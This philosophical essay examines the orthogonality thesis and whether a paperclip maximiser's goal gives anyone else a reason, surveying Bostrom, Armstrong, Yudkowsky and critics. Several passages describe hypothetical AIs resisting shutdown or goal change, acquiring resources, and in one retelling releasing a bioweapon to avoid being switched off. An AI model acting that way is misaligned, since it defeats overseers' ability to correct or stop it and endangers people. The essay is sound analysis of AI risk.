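# The orthogonality of intelligence and goals, and whether a paperclip maximiser's values give anyone else a reason

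## Goals, intelligence and reasons: the terms of the question

The orthogonality thesis is, roughly, the claim that a mind with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal, so a very intelligent agent could want nothing but paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers call this imagined agent the paperclip maximiser, or "Clippy". People who think such an agent is possible usually also think that its wanting paperclips gives nobody else a reason to want them.

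The claim that Clippy is possible is about which minds could exist. Someone could refute it by discovering that any agent clever enough to run a steel industry must eventually lose interest in paperclips. The claim about reasons concerns what counts in favour of what, and a complete catalogue of possible minds would not settle it. The two claims are easy to confuse because both seem to say that goals are arbitrary.

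Either claim could be true without the other. Even if the machine is possible, a philosopher who thinks that everyone has some reason to share every other agent's aims would conclude that everyone has some reason to want paperclips. If the machine is impossible, because every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up caring about something better, the question about reasons still arises for less intelligent agents. A man of ordinary intelligence might be passionate only about paperclips, and one could ask whether his neighbours have any reason to share his passion.

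Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, presents the thesis as a description of reality, not a verdict on how things ought to be. On their account, saying that a paperclip maximiser could exist does not favour paperclips, count against sapient life or support moral relativism. They add that an observer who watched the machine at work would learn which actions lead to more paperclips but not which goals are justified, because the machine never works that out. The claim about reasons therefore needs separate arguments, since the machine's success cannot show that its goal is as good as any other, nor can its mere possibility show that its goal is worthless to everyone else.

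### Goals and intelligence

Having a goal is hard to define, so Stuart Armstrong uses an informal test in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), under which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. The test doesn't require feelings or cravings, so a machine can pass it. It also doesn't distinguish between an agent that makes ice cream for its own sake and one that does it for the money.

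A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake; many writers call it a "terminal value". An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which is an almost purely instrumental goal. People file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about, and hardly anyone would keep filing if the government abolished the tax return.

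The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people seem to value their own survival partly for its own sake. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent might not value survival in this way and still try to stay in existence, because an agent that no longer exists can do little for its goal. Agents with very different final goals would tend to seek similar means, such as continued existence, resources and better technology, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A paperclip maximiser and a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would both have a use for more energy and more computers, so they might behave much alike for a long time.

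In this debate, intelligence is skill at choosing means to ends. Bostrom describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which implies nothing about which ends are worth having. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, and keeps "intelligence" only because everyone already uses it.

Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" for the same thing, because some philosophers use it to mean something more. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares in the normal way about his future pleasures and pains, except that he does not care at all about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks the reader to agree only that the man need not be unintelligent. He could plan flawlessly,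 booking every painful dental appointment for a Tuesday, and regret it only when Tuesday came.

This thin definition of intelligence makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend, but it does not settle whether the thesis is true. It could still turn out that no agent gets very good at prediction and planning without also coming to care about certain things. A thicker definition, on which nothing that devotes itself to paperclips counts as intelligent, would change less than it seems to. Yudkowsky and the other editors at Arbital observe that if an agent can build structures large enough to capture the output of a star, refusing to call it "intelligent" does not make it any less powerful.

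Discussions of such agents often use a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximiser, this could be the number of paperclips, so that a future with a trillion of them scores above a future with a billion, whatever else the two futures contain. A textbook agent takes the action with the highest average score, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Armstrong notes, however, that many agents, including humans, do not run on a separate rule like this.

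### Reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most philosophers who write about reasons start by separating two kinds. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves an agent to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it moves anyone.

*Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit, 2001) describes a case in which a motivating reason is not a normative reason. Parfit is staying in a hotel by a canal and jumps because he falsely believes the hotel is on fire. The supposed fire is his reason in the sense that it moves him, but there is no fire and nothing counts in favour of jumping. A normative reason can also fail to motivate. If the canal is frozen and Parfit doesn't notice, the ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it has no influence on what he does.

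Unlike Parfit's jumper, who has his facts wrong, the paperclip maximiser need not be mistaken about anything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent makes no factual error either. A corrupt finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and she is right that it will. The benefit to the company motivates her, but it does not count in favour of the tax for her as minister. Something else, such as a fall in child obesity, may well do so. An observer could therefore know everything that motivates an agent, and that the agent has made no factual error, without knowing whether anything counts in favour of what it does.

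A normative reason also counts in favour of an action without necessarily settling what to do. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even when the embarrassment it would cause somebody is a stronger reason to keep quiet. So it is a fairly strong claim that the paperclip maximiser's wanting paperclips gives other people no reason to want them, not even a faint one that food, friendship and science would easily outweigh. The claim goes further than the view that people ought not, all things considered, to give up their lives for paperclips, which hardly anybody would dispute.

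To adopt a goal is to come to hold it as a final goal of one's own, which is different from helping, tolerating or trading with someone who holds it. If the machine offered a factory owner a good price for a million paperclips, the owner would have an excellent reason to make them, but could remain indifferent to how many paperclips the universe contains. Someone who denies that anyone has a reason to want paperclips is denying that anyone has a reason to adopt the goal, and can accept that the owner has a reason to make them.

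Philosophers also distinguish reasons by whom they hold for. Agent-relative reasons hold for a particular agent because of its position or aims. For example, a promise gives the person who made it a special reason to keep it. Agent-neutral reasons hold for everyone, and many people think the badness of pain gives reasons of this kind. Someone could accept that the machine has an agent-relative reason to make paperclips but deny that there is any agent-neutral reason to do so.

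Philosophers have long disagreed about where normative reasons come from. Subjectivism about reasons holds that an agent's normative reasons depend on their own desires or values, perhaps after ideal reflection. In its simplest form, the relevant desires are the ones the agent has now. David Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011), usually gives a broader account, on which reasons depend on the contingent concerns the agent would have after some specified procedure, such as learning the relevant facts and thinking them over.

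Objectivism about reasons is the view that normative reasons come from features of the things wanted, not from the wanting. Objectivists and subjectivists often agree about what someone has a reason to do. If Ronnie wants to dance and there will be dancing at the party, a subjectivist thinks he has a reason to go because going would give him something he wants. An objectivist thinks he has a reason to go because of whatever is good about dancing, which may include the pleasure he would take in it. Parfit, an objectivist, thought the deepest disagreement was about reasons for having desires, more than reasons for acting on them. Whether anyone has a reason to want paperclips is a question about reasons for having a desire.

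### Moral truth and motivation

Moral realism, which comes up constantly in arguments about the thesis, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and at least some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought and practice as a further commitment that some accounts include.

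Universal internalism is the view that moral truth necessarily motivates every mind that understands it. This goes well beyond what philosophers ordinarily mean by internalism, which ties motivation to making a moral judgement. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* gives the example of someone who believes that she should take a friend to the airport. She will typically have some inclination to do it, even if she ends up inventing a prior engagement. A strong internalist of the ordinary kind thinks this connection is necessary, and so can say that a machine with no such inclination has never really made a moral judgement. A universal internalist must also hold that if the machine understood what was right, it would be motivated to do it.

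Moral realism alone does not have this consequence. A realist can think that murder is wrong, that its wrongness depends on nobody's opinion, and that a paperclip maximiser could know all this and not care. Arbital's editors therefore see a direct contradiction between the orthogonality thesis and what they call "universalist moral internalism", but none between the thesis and most other positions in moral philosophy.

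### A short history

Armstrong compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's 1739 separation of reason from morality, but considers it narrower because "intelligence" and "final goals" carry fewer normative implications than "reason" and "morality".

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the paperclip goal to illustrate that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. In the same passage he found it just as plausible that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, could have the single goal of serving humanity. He also accepted that, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence could do it better than human thinkers. He still thought the designers would have to choose its original motivations, so he evidently did not expect skill in ethics to determine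 them.

Yudkowsky developed the theme in essays from 2008. In a passage that Bostrom later quoted, he described old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky suggested that the artists had treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, obvious to any creature, and had never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* also cites his work of that year for the image of a machine that tries to increase the number of smiles and covers the galaxy in tiny smiling faces.

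Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, when he pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, along which possible agents can vary freely. A year later, Armstrong defended a narrower version in three steps. He argued that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, that people able to build a human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. He stayed out of the dispute over moral realism because, he said, nobody can currently resolve it with evidence. A draft of *General purpose intelligence* had stated the purpose more bluntly. The paper was aimed at the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality", and it would count as a success if it forced people with that instinct to produce positive arguments for it.

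The thesis implies that nobody can assume a very capable AI system will be good by default or, in the words of *The Problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that "docility and goal agreement" will "come for free with high capability levels". The thesis also leaves open that people can build a good one, since a highly intelligent agent could have good goals.

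## What the orthogonality thesis claims, and what it does not

People who defend the orthogonality thesis defend different versions of it, and evidence that refutes one version may not affect another. The most often quoted version is Bostrom's: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He restates this as the claim that, in principle, an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have "more or less any final goal".

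Bostrom plots logically possible agents as points on a graph, and the thesis claims that few points are empty. He accepts that some are. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. To have a goal, an agent must also connect it to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A chess computer with a text file about paperclips on its hard disk does not have the goal of making paperclips. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

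Limits on memory and processing mostly rule out stupid agents with complex goals, which hardly matters to a debate about very intelligent ones. An agent that wants to be stupid is a harder case for the thesis, because its goal conflicts with high intelligence itself.

Bostrom also hedges with "more or less", twice in one sentence. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take this to mean that he is describing what is typically possible, not stating an infallible principle. On that reading, a few rare exceptions don't refute the thesis. A critic would have to show that there is a broad range of goals that no agent above some level of intelligence could have. The hedge might also seem to exclude the highest levels of intelligence, which would be a large concession. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher,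 considers this in the comments on Arbital's article and doubts it, because Bostrom's other writing suggests that he meant to exclude only low levels.

### Armstrong's narrower versions

Armstrong writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that, for any consistent reasoner that follows fixed rules and can do enough arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove, called its Gödel statement. Suppose an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Becoming that being would not help, because that being cannot prove the statement.

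His less exotic counterexamples are an agent that wants to be much less efficient and one that wants to impress people who would like it to be much less efficient. Such an agent could start at any level of intelligence but would not stay there long, and Armstrong finds it hard to see how it would have become intelligent in the first place. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time.

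The thesis still allows goals that nobody can achieve. An agent could set out to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer B from "A" and "if A then B". It would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

Armstrong's restricted thesis is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He leaves out low intelligence because anyone can make an agent less intelligent. He also drops the claim that agents can "freely vary", meaning that an agent can move freely between combinations of intelligence and goal. The restricted thesis could be true even if an agent could not become more intelligent without its goal changing, because it requires only that a highly intelligent agent with a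 given goal is possible. Denying it, in Armstrong's terms, means asserting that for some such goal, no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world.

An agent can be possible even if nobody could build it. Armstrong says his arguments make the restricted thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but do not prove it. For those agents he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals they could have, with the same exclusions as before. He applies this claim to superintelligent AIs on the condition that people can build them at all.

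Armstrong names two ways to deny the orthogonality thesis. "Incompleteness" is the claim that some large categories of goals are impossible for any superintelligence of human design. "Convergence" is the much bolder claim that every such superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range humans have now. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but people usually argue about convergence. Armstrong concedes that his case against incompleteness is weaker, since it is fairly plausible that some kinds of goal are possible in theory but unattainable in practice.

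### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's versions of the thesis, set out on Arbital, start from a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would have to estimate how many paperclips different plans would produce and look for one that produces a lot. They would also keep growing and eating food, because they would need to stay alive to make paperclips.

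The weak form of the thesis is that some possible agent pursues paperclips as its goal, because making paperclips is a tractable problem, meaning one that a reasoner can solve with a realistic amount of computation. The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", or have any strange gap in its understanding of itself. Yudkowsky summarises the strong form as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals."

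The strong form generalises to any rule U that scores outcomes. An agent that someone pays to get a high U-score has to predict the score each plan would lead to and search for a plan with a high one. An agent that wants a high U-score for its own sake has to do the same. According to the strong form, it faces no other difficulty, so it can do at least as well as the agent working for pay.

Some goals are hopeless by this test. A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a fixed-length number that looks random. An agent might want the hash of the quantum state of the entire universe to equal zero as often as possible. It would fail, but so would people the aliens paid to try, so its failure is not evidence against the strong form.

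The strong form would be false if an agent could want paperclips for their own sake only with a mental defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it worse at planning. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need the defect and could be far more capable. The weak form might survive, because the defective agent would still be possible. It would also count against the strong form if agents had special trouble ensuring that they, or the successors they build, kept wanting paperclips. Arbital's definition of tractability deliberately excludes that kind of trouble, so that the thesis is not true merely by definition.

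Proponents of the thesis allow some exceptions. One is the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. That goal dictates how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about, and the thesis is meant for goals that are only about results.

In the comments on the article, Yudkowsky suggests that the strong form of the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the shortfall in efficiency shrinks towards nothing as systems become more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was too high even if the standard were only 50% efficiency, though he would still call the thesis "very likely" by that standard.

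The gap between 95% and 100% may not matter much. Christiano describes a race between two projects whose productivity varies at random by roughly a factor of two, and estimates that a project with a 5% handicap would still have about a 48% chance of winning, which he calls "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". In practice, he worries more that a sloppy argument can make one approach to AI look 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. He also suggests that systems with more complicated goals might have to do slightly more work to pursue them. If the thesis does fail, he thinks it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, while many people who hope it is false seem to expect the reverse.

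The more recent *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the thesis slightly more cautiously. It claims that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it for the sake of something else. Someone who learns carpentry because they enjoy it need not be a worse carpenter than a neighbour who learns it because they need a table.

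Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently. Their strong thesis is that in any environment more or less every pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible, and the weak one is that for more or less every pairing there is some environment that permits it. They reject the strong thesis. In their main example, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects this to result in more paperclips. A machine that is by far the most powerful agent around has no such motive, and in that case Miller and colleagues accept the thesis in full.

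Bostrom had already allowed for such cases in 2012, when he wrote that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal so that others would trust it. These cases are a problem for the view that intelligent agents never change their goals, but not for Armstrong's restricted thesis, which is about which agents can exist, not which goals they will keep.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it | Who holds it |
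|---|---|---|---|
| Original | More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal | A broad range of goals that no agent above some level of intelligence could have | Bostrom |
| Restricted | High-intelligence agents can exist with almost any goal that is feasibly simple and not about their own intelligence | Such goals that no efficient real-world agent could have | Armstrong |
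| Buildable | If people can build superintelligent AIs, there is very little constraint on the goals those AIs could have | Large categories of goals that no superintelligence of human design could have | Armstrong |
| Weak | For any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it | A tractable goal that no possible agent pursues | Yudkowsky, on Arbital |
| Strong | That agent need be no more complicated or less capable than the goal requires | A goal that agents can pursue well for pay, but only with some handicap for its own sake | Yudkowsky, on Arbital |
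| Every environment | Almost every pairing is possible whatever the surroundings | Surroundings in which a clever agent would give up its goal | Miller and colleagues define it and reject it |

### Possibility and probability

None of these versions is about how often anything happens, so none of them implies that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among the systems people build, or that anyone who builds a very capable system will probably give it a bad goal. A system's capability could still be evidence of what it wants. People could in principle build cars with any goal, but this has almost no bearing on what cars will do.

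The car example comes from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, in the discussion below *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay argues that advocates of work on AI risk defend a modest claim when challenged but use an ambitious one elsewhere, which philosophers call a motte and bailey. The modest claim is that almost any motives could accompany high intelligence. The ambitious claim is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly or, in a stronger version, that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated and a friendly AI is therefore extremely unlikely.

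The essay criticises Bostrom's and Armstrong's wording as misleading, though it does not accuse them of intending to mislead anyone. It starts with "orthogonal", which many people who know some statistics read as "uncorrelated". It also objects to Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint", on the ground that readers will take it to mean that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. One commenter replies that "constraint" does not mean this, and that seems right. A marathon open to everyone puts no constraint on who enters, but its entrants are still much fitter than average.

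The evidence that readers are confused is mixed. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 people answered that, according to the thesis, intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are so small and the results so different that the polls mainly show that wording matters. The essay's better example is a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues, which cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary".

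A hurried reader of Bostrom's article could conclude that the orthogonality thesis itself implies that an AI is more likely to value paperclips than kindness. Just before introducing the thesis, Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. That is a claim about difficulty, and it needs its own argument. Bostrom distinguishes the two claims, and says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence some chosen goal.

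The main reply to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* is that the thesis was only ever a claim about what is possible. The commenter who makes this reply says that "orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" is a bad argument that experts rarely use. Showing that alignment is hard requires other premises, such as instrumental convergence, or the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once a system optimises for it. The commenter is pessimistic about advanced AI, but doubts that human programmers will pick at random from all possible intelligent algorithms. The essay's author answers that the worry was always about the many non-experts who decide where to donate or what career to follow, not about experts.

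Both sides could cite an argument that Yudkowsky once put to the economist Bryan Caplan. He starts from orthogonality, adds instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in capability, and concludes that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. One reader objects that this shows only that AI systems will not necessarily be friendly. Another points out that Yudkowsky immediately gives "further reasons" why the problem might be hard, and the first admits to not having seen them. The charge of switching claims therefore looks weaker in the full passage. But Yudkowsky's conclusion includes the words "by default does things we regard as harmful", which make a claim about likelihood that orthogonality alone cannot support.

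In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats the orthogonality thesis and "alignment difficulty" as separate premises in the case for catastrophic risk. He takes the thesis to mean that training a very intelligent system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. He thinks it is unclear whether the alignment difficulty premise is true.

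Critics also confuse the claims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may be a good reason to expect certain minds and not others, but it does not show that no mind could combine great intelligence with a love of paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, another 2026 essay, grants the possibility and argues that competition would favour agents whose goals involve becoming more intelligent. This argument is also about which agents arise and last, whereas Yudkowsky's strong form is about how complicated an agent with a given goal would have to be.

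Even if the orthogonality thesis is only about possibility, it is useful against the view that intelligence guarantees goodness. The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused", but *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers Yudkowsky as a counterexample. Early in his career he argued for building a superintelligence quickly because he thought it would work out the meaning of life and achieve it. He later changed his mind, partly through thinking about orthogonality, so the thesis is not trivial in every sense. But a commenter on the post correctly observes that it is compatible with any probability of a bad outcome from 0 to 1, which makes it of very little use for estimating that probability.

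A sceptic in the comments on Arbital objects that defenders may keep the thesis true by narrowing what counts as a goal. For example, defenders told the sceptic that circular preferences, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, do not count. The thesis is a tautology if "goal" means whatever a powerful agent can want, and probably false if it means whatever present knowledge has not ruled out, because future discoveries about intelligence will probably rule out more. Someone replied in the same thread that every argument that relies on the thesis still works if one considers only agents without circular preferences, since these include both the paperclip maximiser and the friendly machine. That answer is reasonable as long as defenders state their exclusions in advance, as Armstrong does, and do not add new ones to escape counterexamples.

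### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis does not imply moral relativism. If Anyone Builds It illustrates why with a dialogue between two birds whose species cares deeply about having a correct number of stones in the nest. One of them says that meeting an alien with no sense of humour would not prove that no jokes are funny. Similarly, a machine's indifference to cruelty would not prove that cruelty is acceptable.

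The thesis also doesn't imply that an AI system must have goals, or that it will keep the ones it has. Possible minds include agents with drifting goals, agents that let people correct their goals, and systems with no goals at all. A paperclip maximiser may be able to think about whether paperclips are worth making. According to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), superintelligent agents could reflect on their final goals and sometimes would, but would rarely or never change them outside special game-theoretic situations.

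A particular agent design may allow only a narrow range of goals. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that would need enormous computing power, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Arbital's editors say it would be hard to rework the design to care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world. This is not a counterexample to the thesis, which requires only that some possible design could have that goal. But an engineer working with one design cannot assume that it can be given every goal.

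The orthogonality thesis does not cover which goals people could instil in an AI in practice. Arbital distinguishes it from the claim that at least one feasible way of building advanced AI would let developers insert any goal they chose, and from the claim that feasible methods are varied enough to produce both AIs that share human values and AIs that do not. The thesis could be true and both of these claims false if every feasible method led to the same few goals. Armstrong expects real developers to aim for a narrow range of goals, using specific methods, with varying success. They might also install exactly the goal they intended and later find that they had wanted something else.

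## The standard examples and what each one shows

Most people meet the orthogonality thesis through an example, usually the paperclip maximiser. Several other examples come from moral philosophers who were testing theories about what people, not machines, have reason to want. These can still be useful in the debate about AI, but they don't all support the same claim.

### Paperclips, sand and pi

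Bostrom used the paperclip machine twice in his 2003 paper. In the first passage, it is a superintelligence "whose sole goal is something completely arbitrary", and it resists with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom uses it to illustrate that an artificial mind could have motives quite unlike a human's. In the second passage, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Here Bostrom is warning about carelessness, though he doesn't say how likely the mistake is.

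The LessWrong Wiki defines the machine more exactly, as one whose utility function is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts a thousand years therefore counts for as much as a thousand that last a year each. The machine only has to prefer, of any two actions it has assessed, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips, and it doesn't have to find the best possible plan.

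It is not clear who thought of the example first. The earliest known mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, about hostile AIs with "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to people only because of their own moral make-up. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, but he probably wrote it some months before. Yudkowsky has said that, as far as he knows, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message he remembered writing, in which people lose control of an AI's utility function and the AI makes molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody seems to have found the message.

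The two accounts describe different failures. According to the LessWrong article *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers thought the story was about people giving an AI the wrong goal, which researchers call outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky says he meant inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the AI one goal, but its internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to them. The best way to satisfy that goal might happen to be making a vast number of molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, though nobody had asked for paperclips. When editors renamed the article to reflect this, one LessWrong user objected that a machine that wants actual paperclips is a different idea. The user has a point, but the orthogonality thesis does not depend on how the agent got its goal.

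Popular retellings have drifted further from the original examples, which are about a machine that knows what people mean and wants paperclips anyway. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* describes a typical retelling, in which John asks his superintelligent AI, Mary, to get him as many paperclips as she can. Mary empties his bank account, opens factories, turns the Eiffel Tower into paperclips and releases a bioweapon so that nobody can switch her off. A reader could easily conclude that the danger comes from machines that take requests too literally, and that John should have asked for a fixed number, although a very intelligent machine would know what he meant.

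Even asking for a fixed number of paperclips might not help. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* describes a very powerful AI with the safe-seeming goal of making exactly one million paperclips. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that the AI could never be completely certain it had made the right number, so it would always have a use for more resources to check. This version illustrates instrumental convergence, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent machine would care about paperclips in the first place.

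The example is also not a forecast. The article on squiggles explains that paperclips were convenient because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because people don't have strong feelings about paperclips, as they do about curing cancer or winning wars. Since the example isn't a prediction, the fact that nobody needs that many paperclips is no objection to it, and it isn't evidence about what goals real AI systems will have.

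In 2012 Bostrom added a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates decimal places of pi for ever, to argue against the habit of judging all minds by human ones. He writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains and were close neighbours among all possible minds, however different their personalities may seem. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about some familiar things, such as food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved too, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

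These two machines may be too easy to imagine. Programs that print digits of pi already exist, and their familiarity makes the system the thesis describes seem more ordinary than it is. Existing programs don't look for a faster computer or take precautions against a power cut, but that system would do such things very well to get more digits. The two goals can also lead to quite different behaviour, even if they are equally pointless to people, because the sand counter could finish its job and then only count again, whereas there is always another digit of pi.

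### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a story about a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members cannot say what makes a heap correct, although they agree about small ones, such as 23 and 29. A leader called Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against him. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1,957 were correct. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

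Yudkowsky never states the rule, but a heap is correct when it has a prime number of pebbles. Biko's 91 is 7 times 13, and 1,957 is 19 times 103, so neither is prime.

The pebble-sorters are about to build artificial intelligence. A minority, the Heap Relativists, warn that an AI might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Most of the others think it absurd that such an intelligent mind could believe that. They are sure that even an AI built by Biko to make heaps of 91 would see its mistake once it became clever enough, and would rewrite its utility function to prefer 101 or 103. History seems to support them. Fish make no heaps, the pebble-sorters' nearest evolutionary cousins make heaps of only 2 or 3, with an occasional 9, and richer and better educated civilisations have come to agree about larger and larger heaps.

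An outsider can easily see the mistake. The pebble-sorters got better at making correct heaps as they got cleverer because they already wanted to make them, so their history is no evidence of what a machine that wants something else would do. Biko's AI could work out instantly that 91 is not prime, and even that this is why later generations scattered his heaps, without losing any interest in heaps of 91. Yudkowsky is criticising people who see that educated people have become more humane over the centuries and infer that a superintelligence would be more humane still.

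One reader objected in the comments that a superintelligent AI programmed to make "correct" heaps would soon realise that its makers meant primes, and so would never make a heap of 8. That is probably true, but it assumes that the makers had already got the machine to want whatever they meant by "correct", a step the pebble-sorters in the story think they can skip. Another reader found it hard to believe that a species with computers had never noticed prime numbers, and got the reply that a thought experiment doesn't have to be plausible. That is fair, because the story would work equally well with a rule that was harder to spot, though fewer readers would recognise it.

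The story is much weaker as an argument about morality. Readers start out certain that prime heaps don't matter, and Yudkowsky gives no argument in the story that the same is true of kindness. A moral realist can say that the pebble-sorters are wrong about what matters and that people who care about suffering are right. Another commenter said, roughly, that if there is an absolute morality that AIs are smart enough to find, they will find it. The comparison with pebbles also doesn't settle whether they would act on it.

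### Grass, Tuesdays and Caligula

The political philosopher John Rawls imagined a human counterpart to the sand counter in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass, though he is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls was testing his theory that what is good for a person depends, roughly, on the plan of life that person would rationally choose. He accepted that a good life for this man would centre on counting grass. But he said that anyone who met such a man would first look for another explanation, for example that he was neurotic and counted grass to avoid other people.

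The man looks much like a small paperclip maximiser, with his talent for mathematics and his pointless final goal. One important difference is that he enjoys counting grass, while the paperclip maximiser need not enjoy anything. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only thing worth wanting could therefore say that the man wants what everybody wants and gets it from an unusual source. Rawls's conclusion is also only about what is good for the man himself, so it gives his neighbours no particular reason to care how much grass he has counted.

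The man in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is harder to make sense of. Parfit rules out ignorance as the explanation. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday would hurt much more than one on Wednesday, that he himself would be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. His indifference is a bare fact about him. Parfit wanted to show that a desire can be irrational even when it rests on no false belief, because the fact that some agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

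Bostrom borrowed the case to defend the orthogonality thesis against the objection that a fully rational agent would never devote itself to paperclips, so a sufficiently intelligent one wouldn't either. He can accept the premise but reject the conclusion, because the Tuesday man may be irrational without being unintelligent. The man would lack some sensitivity to what Bostrom calls "objective reason". In the same way, a critic could call the paperclip maximiser deeply irrational and still accept that it is more intelligent than they are.

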